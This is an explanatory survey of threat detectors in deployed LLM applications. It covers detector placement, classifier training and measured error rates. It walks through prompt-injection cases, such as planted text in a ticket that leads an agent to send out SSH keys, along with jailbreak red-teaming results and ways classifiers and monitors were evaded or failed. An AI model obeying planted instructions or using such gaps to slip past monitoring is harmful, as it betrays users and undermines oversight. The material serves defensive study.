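# Threat detection models built into deployed AI applications

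## What a built-in detector is and what it guards against

A threat detector built into an AI application is a model or a rule that scores live activity in the application and raises an alert when the score passes a set threshold. These applications run on large language models and include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search a company's files, coding tools, and agents, which plan a task and carry it out step by step with other software. A detector may score one user message, a web page the application has fetched, a command the model proposes to run, or several weeks of traffic from one account. Detectors range in size from a short list of text patterns to a second language model that reads the first one's output.

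Companies add built-in detectors because training does not make a model safe against every input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect attacks as a normal part of running these applications and monitor for them continuously, as security teams already do on ordinary computers. Few engineers would dispute their premise that complex software always has defects. Their stronger claim, that missing monitoring is a bigger barrier to trustworthy deployment than model capability, is a matter of judgement, and they make it in a position paper.

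### The parts of an AI application

The model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Ordinary program code, called the client, does everything else. It places the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's words. It may also add documents from a database or the web and notes from earlier sessions. It keeps a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, such as "search the mailbox" or "issue a refund". It also identifies the user's account and checks what that account is allowed to do.

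Zhang and colleagues break a typical request into eight stages. The user sends a prompt, the client looks up the available tools, and the client passes the combined text to the model, which may draw on retrieved documents and memory. The model answers with a plan and some tool calls. The client runs the calls, assembles the results into a new prompt, gets a final response from the model and delivers it to the user. In an agent, the middle stages can repeat many times. The model only requests actions such as opening a file or sending an email. The client carries them out, so a detector can intervene between the request and the action.

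All of this material reaches the model as one stretch of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) identifies this as the root of the problem, because the same natural language serves as data, instruction and policy, and the markers developers put between them do not enforce a separation. The damage depends on what the application has permission to do. A sentence harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

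### What the detectors guard against

Five kinds of trouble account for most of what operators want to catch.

- Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text the model reads, to make it act against its user or operator. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent summarises a page of product reviews, and hidden text on the page tells it that the user has authorised a payment to the page's creator.
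- Jailbreaks and misuse: a user presses a model for help it was trained to refuse, such as breaking into a company's servers, or simply asks and gets it.
- Data and credential leakage: an assistant answers an employee's question from a personnel file that the employee has no right to open, or an agent pastes a password into an outgoing message.
- Model copying: a competitor sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers.
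- Runaway resource use: an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls a paid service all night.

Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety rules, and "prompt injection" for getting an application to treat an attacker's text as instructions; a jailbreak can be one goal of an injection. For a detector, the practical difference is that the hostile text in a jailbreak comes from the user, while in an injection it often arrives inside a document or a tool result and the user is the victim. Misuse has lately become the more urgent worry in cybersecurity. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) links capable models to a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026. The last item on the list need not involve an attacker.

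Detectors are rarely the only defence against these problems, and sometimes not the best one. Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed controls wherever a rule can be enforced outside the model, such as narrow tool permissions, spending limits, and human approval for irreversible steps. A cap on tool calls ends a runaway loop without any classifier. Detectors are for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether the person asking for a network scan is defending the network or attacking it.

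### Where a detector can sit, and who can install it

The model host, the company that runs the model on its own servers, has the widest choice of detectors. It has access to the prompts, the responses and the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added probes to live deployments of Gemini, the company's main model family. Hosts also run text and image classifiers that customers can adjust. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes one such set, which grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four severity levels and by default filters content rated medium or higher. The set also includes an optional jailbreak classifier.

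A developer who uses a model over the network through an API cannot read its activations, because the API returns only the output. Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent* that text guardrails work with any model, including one behind an API, but can examine only text. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can also install probes. Undercurrent is an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a widely used engine for serving models, but users must supply the trained probes.

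Developers can add checks in the application's own code. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its toolkit for building agents lets developers attach checks to the user's input, the final output, and individual tool calls. Placement matters because, in a chain of several agents, the input check runs only for the first agent and the output check only for the one that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers who want every custom tool call checked to put the check next to the tool.

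A security team that cannot edit the application can run detection at a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its traffic to models and tools. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway plug-in that forwards traffic to Amazon's detection service. By default it inspects only inputs, and an administrator has to turn on inspection of responses. The remaining place for detection is the user's own computer, where coding agents increasingly run and where security software may already record processes and files. No single location covers everything. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) shows that a gateway receives the full content of the tool requests that pass through it, while monitoring in the operating system's core records nearly every action but not its content.

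### Inline and out-of-band operation

An inline detector can stop a request before it completes. An out-of-band detector reads copies or logs and raises its alerts afterwards.

An inline check can run before the model starts or alongside it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* offers both modes for checks on user input. By default, the check starts alongside the model, which keeps the delay low, but the model may already have spent tokens or run a tool by the time the check flags the input. In blocking mode, the model starts only after the check has finished. The default wastes a little computation in a chatbot, but blocking is probably worth the delay for an agent that can issue refunds.

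Responses raise the same choice, since most applications show an answer while the model is still writing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. The synchronous setting holds back each piece of the answer until it has been scanned. The asynchronous setting sends each piece immediately and scans in the background, so a user may read some unsuitable text before the filter blocks the rest. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default of 50 characters between checks for Bedrock agents, while Kong gives 50 tokens as an example, which is roughly four times as much English text. Smaller pieces let the filter reject a bad answer sooner but require more calls to it.

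For probes, Khatri gives an approximate formula. If an inline probe reads *m* positions at each step of generation, and each reading takes time *t<sub>c</sub>* to copy the activations and *t<sub>p</sub>* to score them, the added delay per step is

Δ ≈ *m* (*t<sub>c</sub>* + *t<sub>p</sub>*).

Reading three layers at one millisecond each takes 3 milliseconds per token, or 1.5 seconds over a 500-token answer. An operator can cap the wait with a timeout, but must then choose whether the detector fails open, which lets the request continue when time runs out, or fails closed, which stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitoring and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. OpenAI likewise tells developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to fail closed when a review times out. On a shared server, vLLM processes many users' requests in one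 batch, so when a probe with such a timeout holds up one request, every other request in the batch also waits.

Out-of-band detectors don't have these constraints and can take seconds or days. Khatri's asynchronous probes read from a queue that holds 32 records by default and drops the oldest when it fills, so an overloaded probe loses data without the user noticing. This mode still suits some threats, such as model copying, where a single query looks like any other and evidence builds up only over thousands of them. It suits payments and folder deletions less well, because an alert that arrives afterwards can only start a clean-up.

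### The inheritance from intrusion detection

The idea of watching a running system for signs of abuse long predates language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) cites a technical report in which James Anderson suggested that an intruder using someone else's account would show up through odd hours, unusual frequency, or abnormal volumes and patterns of access.

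Dorothy Denning made this into a general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her premise was that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally. The computer records who did what to which file or program, builds a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour, and reports departures from it. In one of her tests, an observation counts as abnormal when it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the average of past ones. Chebyshev's inequality implies that this happens by chance at most 1/*d*² of the time, whatever the shape of the data. For *d* = 4, the limit is about 6%.

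Denning's method is anomaly detection. The alternative, usually called signature detection by security engineers, is to define in advance what an attack looks like and search for matches (Axelsson's broader term is "policy detection"). Signatures tend to identify known attacks precisely but miss new ones. Anomaly detectors can catch an attack that nobody has described, but they also flag harmless users who change their habits. Most prompt classifiers today are closer to signature detection because they learn from labelled examples of attacks, although they can also recognise wordings that aren't on any list. Detectors that compare an agent's session with its usual behaviour derive more directly from Denning's method.

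By 2010 researchers had published many machine-learning detectors for network intrusions, but operators used few of them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, given how well the same techniques worked for filtering spam and recommending products. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, while anomaly detection requires finding things unlike any of them. They added that errors do far more harm in security than in shopping recommendations, that normal network traffic varies enormously, and that good data for training and testing hardly existed. They also noted that an alert that only marks activity as unusual does not tell an analyst what has happened.

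Some of these difficulties have eased for language-model applications. A prompt classifier learns from both attacks and harmless requests, which is the kind of task Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was good at. Training data is also easier to produce. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled passages, many of which came from an automated system that attacks models. The rest of Sommer and Paxson's argument still seems right. People type almost anything into a chatbot, so "normal" is at least as hard to define as it was for network traffic, and Alfano and colleagues call the line between defensive and offensive security work highly nuanced.

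### Measuring a detector's errors

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The 10% it misses is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, here 2.9%. An operator can always measure the flag rate on live traffic, but the other measures require someone to establish which requests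 were attacks.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, because the detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Axelsson plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers like the AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but that can also make it misleading for an operator. Much of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use in production, because they would flag a tenth or a half of all harmless traffic. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still miss most attacks at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

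Recall is more useful when it is reported at a fixed false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, where a trace is the ordered record of a whole agent session. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. A passage is one request, action or explanation within a trace, so the 5% limit applies to sessions while the recall figures count passages. A long session gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm, so flagging 5% of sessions usually means a much lower rate per passage. The researchers also chose harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, so everyday traffic would probably set off fewer alarms.

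## The signals that detectors watch

The threats a detector can catch depend on which records of the application's activity it receives. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an account of agent monitoring at Uber, gives a useful example for comparing these records. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work requests. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers, and then makes a web request.

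An agent that reads a ticket, opens a key file and then accesses the web may have obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in the ticket, and sent the key away. Natanzi and Tang list tickets among the kinds of content that outsiders can use in this way. But if the ticket is about a failed login to a server, the agent may have opened the key file to check its format and looked up the error message on the web.

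### What each signal reveals

The user's prompt shows what the user wanted. If the user asked only for a summary of a support ticket, the model has no reason to open a key file. A planted instruction would be in the ticket, so a detector has to score the ticket as well as the prompt. This text can reveal an attempted attack but not whether it succeeded, because the model may ignore a hostile instruction, and the final response may be an ordinary summary even if a key left the machine.

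Tool names are easy to record and contain little private information. In this session they might be "fetch ticket, read file, web request", which is already an odd sequence for a summarization task. But coding agents routinely read files and fetch pages, and if an agent does everything through one general tool for running commands, the log contains the same name three times.

Tool arguments are the values the agent passes with a call, and results are what the tool returns. When an agent reads an SSH key and then makes a web request, these are the most informative signals because they identify the file and the web address. An SSH key pair has a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which people routinely give to hosting services. The file path usually shows which one the agent opened. If the file's contents reappear in the web request, the agent has sent the key. The arguments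 and results don't show whether the user wanted that, and a detector may have to look several turns back in the conversation to find out.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and Li and colleagues collect it because it shows how the agent interpreted the request. A sentence about "verifying the key as the ticket asks" would suggest that the ticket caused the action. But operators often don't have this record. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, even logs of complete requests and responses leave out the model's extended thinking. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only tool calls, because confidentiality rules often block access to prompts and internal reasoning. Written reasoning is also the model's own account, and it may omit what actually influenced the action.

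A probe trained to recognise planted instructions in the model's activations might give an earlier warning, while the model is still reading the ticket and before it has requested any tool. But activations don't show what the client did afterwards, and some operators can't read them.

Token counts and timing are better for detecting faults than theft. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) derives 16 features from agent traces, including token totals, delays and the path of calls, to find runs that went wrong without reporting an error. A looping agent stands out in these measurements, but the theft of a key doesn't, because a key file is at most a few thousand characters long and takes a fraction of a second to send. Timing can also help distinguish agents from people. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI that has escaped human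 control, notes that agents running around the clock don't keep human schedules.

Account identity connects a session to a person with known permissions and a history. In the ticket session, the account belongs to the legitimate user, so it looks normal. The recorded identity may also be too broad to show which customer is using a service. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists the user's email address among the fields on every event from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But when a developer builds a service for many customers on Anthropic's toolkit, the logs identify the service's own credential unless the developer adds the customer's identity to each request. One engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* considered it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both increasingly use the same devices and interfaces. The engineer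 recommended monitoring agents as if they were human.

Records of processes, files and network connections on the user's computer can confirm that something opened the key file and contacted an outside address, even if the agent's own log omits it. They don't contain the request that led to those actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents that employees run without approval, formalises this limit. It distinguishes a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, such as the names of the software and of the remote service. An agent and an ordinary script are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

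The two researchers tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. The researchers acknowledge that richer behavioural measurements might do better than the two rules. They studied how to recognise agents, not attacks, but the same difficulty arises in the ticket session, where a backup script that reads the key file and connects to a server would leave much the same records.

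Judging the ticket session confidently therefore requires combining several signals. The prompt shows what the user asked for, the arguments show the file and the destination, and the ticket's text or the agent's reasoning shows the cause. Host records can confirm that the connection took place.

### How operators collect the signals

Most of what happens inside an application reaches a detector through tracing, in which the application's own code records each step. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for these records. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. As *A^2E* (2026) explains, spans from the same run share an identifier, and links between parent and child spans show how one operation led to another. For example, an agent's web request can appear beneath the step that led to it. *When Agentic Executions Fail*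 (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans, and adds that a useful trace must also include each agent's identity, any guardrail decisions, and the exchanges between agents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the fields standard names so that one detector can process traces from different products. The conventions recommend recording token counts and tool names, but make messages, tool arguments and tool results opt-in. A default trace of the ticket session would therefore omit both the path of the key file and the content of the web request. The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* shows that the fields have moved to a separate repository and now include the number of tokens used for reasoning and the time until the first piece of an answer arrives.

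Tracing covers only code that developers have instrumented. With OpenTelemetry, they have to add spans by hand for any tool that the automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, programs that Claude Code starts do not inherit its telemetry settings, so a script it launches may export nothing. The agent toolkit also sends traces only every five seconds by default, and loses any unsent ones if the process is killed. When tracing works, it can make an investigator's work much easier. For example, in Cowork, its desktop agent, Anthropic attaches the same identifier to every event that a prompt triggers and records whether a person approved each action.

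A gateway records only the tool calls that pass through it, so if the agent in the ticket session read the key file locally, the gateway would not record it. Li and colleagues preferred a sensor on employees' computers, arguing that gateways require changes to the agents, don't work with streamed responses, and don't capture context such as the originating prompt and the software installed on the machine.

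A network monitor that cannot decrypt traffic can still measure its size and timing, which can reveal a lot about its content. Canale and Soulis cite work in which Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to infer the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted responses. But the monitor cannot identify the process or user that produced the traffic, and a model running on the user's own computer produces no external traffic.

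Endpoint sensors, which run on the user's computer, can identify the process and the user. They miss agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, and a sensor on the main system generally cannot monitor activity inside virtual machines or containers, which are isolated environments for running software. Periodic scans can also miss activity between runs. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to run once an hour, and in their tests about one scan in three found an agent that was active only intermittently. When a model provider shared its network addresses with other services, the detector could identify the provider for only one to five minutes after the computer looked up the address.

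Some tools combine data from the application and the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of an operating system. The tool captures the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, and records the agent's file and network activity. To link an action to a model response, it checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether its file name, address or command appears in the response. In a test much like the ticket session, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model judged the actions inconsistent with the agent's task. Monitoring slowed three development tasks by 2.9% on average.

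This linking fails when an action takes effect hours later, in a process that the agent did not start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to the files and connections an agent touches. A program that later opens a labelled file inherits the link to the original exchange with the model. The labels and monitoring added at most 8% to the running time of three tasks. The evidence that either tool can detect attacks consists of a few case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

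### How much content adds to detection

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse a detector performs without access to content. The study covers tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Zavrak converted each session into a graph with tool calls as nodes. Some edges join consecutive calls. Others join two calls when text from the start of one result reappears in the arguments of a later call, as it would if the agent copied a key from a file into a web request. Zavrak ignored results longer than 1,000 characters when drawing the second kind of edge, so a long key would not produce one.

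Each node carried metadata, content, or both. The metadata was the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the result. The content was embeddings of the arguments and the result, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, drawn from 80 tasks. The attacks altered the tools' inputs, their outputs or, in 82% of cases, both.

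The AUROC was about 0.64 with metadata alone, but every neural network that Zavrak tested reached at least 0.89 with content. The graph contributed little, since a network without edges scored 0.896. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, did best, reaching 0.975 on embeddings pooled over the whole session. At its standard threshold, the best ensemble caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones.

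Zavrak also found a flaw in a common way of testing such detectors. Many sessions in a dataset carry out the same task. If researchers divide the sessions at random, the same tasks turn up in training and in the test, and a detector can score well by memorising which tools belong to which task. Zavrak compared random division with a stricter one that kept the tasks separate:

| Information used | AUROC, separate tasks | AUROC, shared tasks | Inflation |
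|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 10.1 points |

An operator who buys a metadata detector because it scored 0.90 on a random split could therefore find that it scores closer to 0.64 on new tasks.

The 0.64 is not evidence against all metadata, because the attacks mostly changed the text passing through the tools, not the choice of tools. Zavrak's metadata also did not include timing, token counts or account identity. The sequence of tools in the ticket session is unusual, so a metadata detector might do better there.

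The content scores, however, may be too high. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from a single model, while the harmless ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the detectors may have partly learned that model's style. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the tree ensembles scored only 0.76 to 0.78. Recall also varied by attack type. In one run on RAS-Eval, a neural network detected 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and outputs but only 37% of those that altered inputs alone.

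Realistic training data is hard to find. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) describes using a language model to write artificial traces because public datasets contain few labelled malicious ones. Zavrak cites a false positive rate of 66.7% for the resulting detector.

Zavrak's detector needs the complete graph, so it can classify only finished sessions. That is good enough for audits and investigations, but in the ticket session the alert would arrive after the key had leaked.

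### The privacy cost of recording content

Prompts and tool results help a detector most, but operators also have the most reason not to keep them, because they can include personal data, source code and passwords. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing them by default, citing storage costs, regulation, and the need to separate access to user data from access to operational data. Under its guidance, a company can leave the content out, record it in the trace where privacy rules permit, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, since the company can then restrict who reads the content.

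Operators can also record only some of the content. Anthropic's toolkit has separate switches for prompts, tool arguments, full tool inputs and outputs, and complete exchanges with the model. With only the arguments switched on, the log of the ticket session would show the key file's path but not its contents. The key could still end up in the log if the agent included it in the command that made the web request.

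Redaction removes secrets from logs before they are stored. Uber does this with automated scanning where possible, keeps its agent telemetry for 13 months, and gives access only to security staff, according to Li and colleagues. Long retention helps when an attack is discovered late, but it also means more data is exposed if the logs are stolen. Natanzi and Tang list logs and telemetry as places where private data can leak, and insiders with log access as possible attackers. Redaction can also make detection harder. If the scanner replaces every secret with the same marker, an analyst can no longer check whether the text in a web request matches a secret in a file. Replacing each secret with a code computed from it and a separately stored key would preserve the match.

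Some customers don't allow a provider to store their prompts or responses. An inline detector can still score the text in memory and keep only the result. A detector that needs the whole session must hold it in memory until the session ends, and one that compares weeks of traffic has to rely on metadata. Zavrak notes that the metadata-only version, with its AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option where rules restrict inspecting content. Alerts are also harder to investigate, because the analyst has no text to check them against. For the ticket session, the record might contain only a high score and three tool names, which would fit a stolen key or a failed login equally well.

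## Classifiers that read prompts and responses

Operators who can inspect prompts and responses usually do so with a text classifier, a program that turns text into a score. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts these tools into three groups: fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches email addresses; classifiers trained on examples, which handle new attacks better; and language models that judge the text. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it builds the trained classifiers that block its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

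### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a written policy that lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. Their chemical-weapons version blocks content that would help someone obtain or produce the most dangerous chemicals, and allows school laboratory procedures and the chemistry of cleaning products. It also allows requests that are harmful in other ways, such as how to make a fake ID, leaving those to other safeguards.

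Adding training examples based on the allowed list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

A version of Claude that doesn't refuse harmful requests then writes the training examples. It produces requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless responses to them, and a second model filters out any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. For a later version of the classifier, they left out examples from an automated attack-writing system because its supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories.

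Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing language model on these examples. The best starting point was a base model, one trained only to predict text. A model already trained to refuse dangerous requests did worse, probably because it had learned a broader definition of harm that conflicted with the policy.

The prompt classifier puts the conversation into a template that contains a question about whether it breaks the policy and the start of an answer, "The dialog was". Its score is the probability that the model assigns to "harmful" as the next word.

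The response classifier needs a score after every token, because users see the answer as it appears. The researchers add a small output layer that gives, after token *t*, a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that the complete response is harmful. Training minimises

*L* = λ *L*<sub>text</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *B*(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*).

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. *B* is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty of −log *p<sub>t</sub>* when the response is harmful and −log(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) when it is harmless, so a confident mistake gets a far larger penalty than a hesitant one. *L*<sub>text</sub> is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, which the researchers keep with weight λ to limit overfitting.

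Over the first three quarters of training, they gradually replace *p<sub>t</sub>* with the highest score so far. This matches live use, where the detector can't reverse a decision to stop a response. It also means one high score early in a harmless response adds to the penalty at every later token.

### Setting the threshold and scoring live text

Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds using two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could raise the false alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the whole system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single WildChat requests.

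The prompt classifier runs first. If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer. The response classifier updates its score with each token and stops the answer when the score crosses the threshold. By then the user may already have read something harmful. To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each response that the response classifier had blocked at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. Of these shortened responses, 117 still contained harmful information, which is 1.17% of all attempts.

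The software around the classifier can also fail. During testing, the classifier flagged the response to one attack, but a fault in the deployment let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As a result, the attack appeared to defeat the whole system.

### Asking a general model to judge

An operator can skip the training and write instructions for a general-purpose model instead. This needs no dataset, and the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, prompted with instructions alone, with a request to reason before answering, or with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks than any of these setups, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

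A judge costs more to run because it has to read nearly as much as the model it protects, and the cost rises quickly if the judge is also as large as that model. In a sample of Claude traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average response about 600. Reasoning adds roughly 230 to 250 tokens per verdict. More worked examples improved the judge's accuracy, but each one lengthens the prompt. A judge of this kind also doesn't easily support scoring at every token.

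The accuracy result is probably out of date, since the judge was a 2024 model and current models are much stronger. The argument about cost should last longer, because fine-tuning lets a small model do one narrow job well. Prompted judges still make sense for policies that change often and for rechecking the few items that a cheaper detector has flagged.

### What the first generation achieved and cost

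Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bounty programme. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably extracts detailed answers across a whole field. Nobody got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product.

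An improved version, trained on the chemical-weapons policy, cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same article reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The improved classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

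Sharma and colleagues measured that increase on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. It is a rise in the overall flag rate, which counts correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, but requests for chemical weapons are so rare that nearly all of the extra refusals were probably false alarms. The rate of false alarms also depends on what the policy covers. With the prototype's constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

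The classifiers wrongly blocked chemists more often than other users. On 1,000 everyday chemistry questions from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much more technical. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers think the small ones aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

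### Reading the response together with its prompt

The first generation scored responses without their prompts. This loses information, because an answer such as "Yes, two hours is enough" could be about bread dough or something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers evaded the older design partly because it scored prompts and responses separately.

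Their replacement is the exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then scores the response along with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Caching lets the classifier reuse its earlier computation instead of reprocessing the conversation for every batch. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier already scored exchanges well, so they used it without special training. The new design uses about 50% more compute than the old one because a Haiku-sized model now scores the responses instead of a smaller one.

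To compare the two designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and invited red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| | Older design | Exchange classifier |
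|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals of production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The vulnerability rate fell by about half, but the two designs had only 15 vulnerabilities between them. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the designs were equally robust, it would be expected to have about 3.7 of the vulnerabilities. It had two, and the binomial probability of two or fewer by chance is about 25%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from the exchange classifier being twice as vulnerable to being about one-nineteenth as vulnerable.

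Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every query as an independent attempt, while a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea. The two designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little because the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

A later system gives the new design some further support. It put an exchange classifier behind a screening model that uses less compute, and had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate. Combining the two results lowers the probability that such a gap would arise by chance to about 8%, although the questions and rewards had changed by then. Since there was also a sensible reason to expect an improvement, exchange classifiers are likely more robust, but it is much less certain that they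 halve the number of vulnerabilities.

### Prompt-injection detectors for developers

Anthropic's classifiers protect models that the company hosts. Developers who build applications on other companies' models can add ready-made detectors, many of which look for prompt injection.

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier that anyone can download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version, which had 86 million parameters and separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. The second version, released in 2025, has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta explains in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that it dropped the injection label because the category was too broad to be useful. The classifier now flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they include a harmful request, so it cannot replace a classifier for dangerous content.

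Meta also changed the training penalty to discourage overfitting to harmless examples. On its private test of English jailbreaks, the AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, which shows how misleading the AUROC can be. A smaller version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor, while the larger version took 92 milliseconds.

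Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to split longer text into segments. A web page of 5,000 tokens has to be split into ten. If each harmless segment independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag almost 10% of harmless pages of that length. Errors on the same page are probably related, which would lower the figure, but long documents are still more likely than short ones to set off a false alarm.

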